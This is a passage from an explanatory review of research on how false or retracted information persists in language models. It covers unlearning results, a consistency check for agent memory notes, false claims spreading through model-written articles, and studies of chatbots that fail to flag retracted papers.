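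The simplest method they tested, gradient difference, minimises

loss = average log p(answers to forget) + λ × average [−log p(answers to keep)].

The first term makes the answers about the retracted claim less likely. The second protects other knowledge, and λ sets its weight. The table shows how often two small models still gave the exact answer about the retracted papers before and after unlearning. The last row uses a different method, negative preference optimisation, also with a term to protect other knowledge.

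| Model and method | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference, trained on set 1 | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference, trained on set 2 | 84.6% → 44.1% | 87.9% → 54.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference, trained on set 1 | 84.6% → 67.9% | 76.2% → 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, preference method, trained on set 1 | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% |

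Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly limited to the questions used in training. The first and third rows fit this, but in the second row much of the forgetting carried over to the other questions, and in the last row all of it did. In the last case, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 51.1%, and its accuracy on findings from other papers that the retracted ones had cited fell from 83.7% to 66.2%. A developer who tests only the wording used in training could easily think that the model has forgotten a claim it still uses to answer other questions.

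### False entries in an agent's memory

An agent that works over many sessions often keeps notes outside the conversation. Before a new call, software searches these notes and copies the relevant ones into the context, so a false note can return whenever a later task matches it, even if the developer clears the conversation every time. A summary that records an open question as settled can return the same way.

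In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a check that runs before the system saves a note. The system asks a language model five times to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports the note, and saves the note only if the average rating is at least 0.7. For example, if the source gives Alice's graduation year as 2012, the check should reject a note that gives it as 2015.

In each test, half of the proposed notes were false by design. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The last column is calculated from the other two.

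| Source of the notes | False notes in what the system saved | Correct notes saved | False notes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long real conversations | 34.1% | 58% | about 30% |
| Shorter conversations between assigned characters | 36.7% | 93% | about 54% |
| Short generated documents | 1.2% | 100% | about 1% |

The check worked almost perfectly on the short documents, but Zhang and Li treat that result as an upper limit because the documents were unambiguous and some of the false notes contradicted themselves. In the shorter conversations, more than half of the false notes still passed the check. In the long conversations, the check also rejected 42% of the correct notes, often because the supporting evidence was implicit or spread over many messages.

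Both conversation tests were easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the researchers had already put the correct facts into the memory, so the check could compare a false note with them. They did this to keep the evidence available for later questions, but it also meant that those tests could not show whether the check improved the agent's answers. On the short documents, the check raised an answer-quality score from 0.474 to 0.840.

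The check also depends on the source being right. If an incident report wrongly states that a manager approved a command, a note recording the approval agrees with its source and should pass. When someone later corrects the report, the developer has to find and delete every note based on it, which is much easier if each note records its source.

### Claims that survive from article to article

False information can also come back after the original is deleted if a model has repeated it in a report that another model uses as a source. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated small communities in which models wrote short articles from conflicting accounts of an event. Each writer received six items with the false version and two with the true one. After two rounds, writers in one condition also received the community's previous articles, while writers in the other received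 more outside material instead.

Liu used twelve facts and four models, and compared 96 articles from each condition in the final round. The complete false claim appeared in 85 articles when the writers received only outside material and in 92 when they also read earlier articles, a rise of 7.3 percentage points. However, the number of articles that presented the claim as true fell from 22 to 14.

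For example, the false version of one story placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. Articles in the reuse condition tended to report that most community posts placed the event in Houston, without stating which location was correct. A check for false assertions alone would pass such an article, even though the next writer could still get every detail of the false claim from it.

The rise in complete false claims comes mostly from Kimi-K2.6, which accounts for six of the seven additional articles. DeepSeek and GLM show no change. The false claim was also so common in the outside material that some models had little room to repeat it more often.

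Liu then tried to interrupt the process by editing earlier articles. In the NASA case, the edit replaced the mention of Houston with "one location", but the next article named Houston anyway because other sources still did. Across the twelve facts, the false claim appeared without being rejected in 35 of 48 articles with unedited histories and in 36 of 48 after the edits. This is a weak test of the edits, since more than half of the history articles contained nothing Liu could edit under the rules. For one additional fact, a misquotation, removing the detail did stop one of the two models from repeating it.

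In the experiment, a true account competed with the false one, which was never retracted. But it shows why a developer who removes a false report from a monitor's context should also look for later reports based on it. Several documents that repeat the same claim may all come from one mistaken source, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, but the original text may already be in a model's training data. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to grade 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections or unresolved doubts. The model graded each paper 30 times from its title and abstract, using the quality levels of the UK's national research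 assessment.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average score between 3 and 4, on a scale where 4 means world-leading. The tests used GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even at the time, September 2024. But the problems with nearly all the papers had become public before the model's training data ended.

The researchers had accidentally entered the retraction notice in place of the abstract for two more papers. These papers' grades averaged 1.01 and 1.13. The model may have graded them low because of the notice or because there was no research to assess.

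Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1.1% were that the claim was false. A retracted claim can still be true, but at least one of these was false. It was about a supposed early cheetah species known only from a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model's answers consistently cast doubt on five claims, all of them medical and three about COVID-19.

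These results leave open whether the model did not know about the retractions or failed to use what it knew. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three newer open-weight models, without internet access, directly about 161 of the papers. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The three models recognised 14 papers in common, and chance would predict fewer than one, so they had evidently learned about some retractions. Their explanations of why the papers had been retracted were usually wrong.

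The models were much better at recognizing retracted papers when the text contained a retraction notice. Three papers in a comparison set happened to have "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and the models recognized the retraction in eight of nine answers. They called a sound paper retracted in only about 0.1% of usable answers. For a judge that grades research, a notice in the context therefore seems far more dependable than the model's memory of one.

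AI tools that can search the internet do not always check whether a paper has been retracted. Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. One of them, SciSpace, included retracted papers without a warning in eight of its 15 topic overviews, compared with three for ChatGPT 5. The scoring was strict, since describing a paper as "heavily criticized" counted as an error.

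Asking a chatbot to screen a reading list for retracted papers is no safer, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. In the test it describes, 21 chatbots checked a list of 132 publications. They were unreliable and gave different answers to the same prompt.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, and a newer tool may check retractions routinely. To measure this, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that write scientific papers:

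score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support).

A system that cites 500 papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.998. Retractions are rare in science as a whole, so a system that never checks for them could score about as well. The test is informative on disputed topics, where retracted papers are common. One study cited in *Dead Science Walking* tested three chatbots on such a topic, stem-cell research, and found that they had used 84 of 93 retracted articles in their answers.
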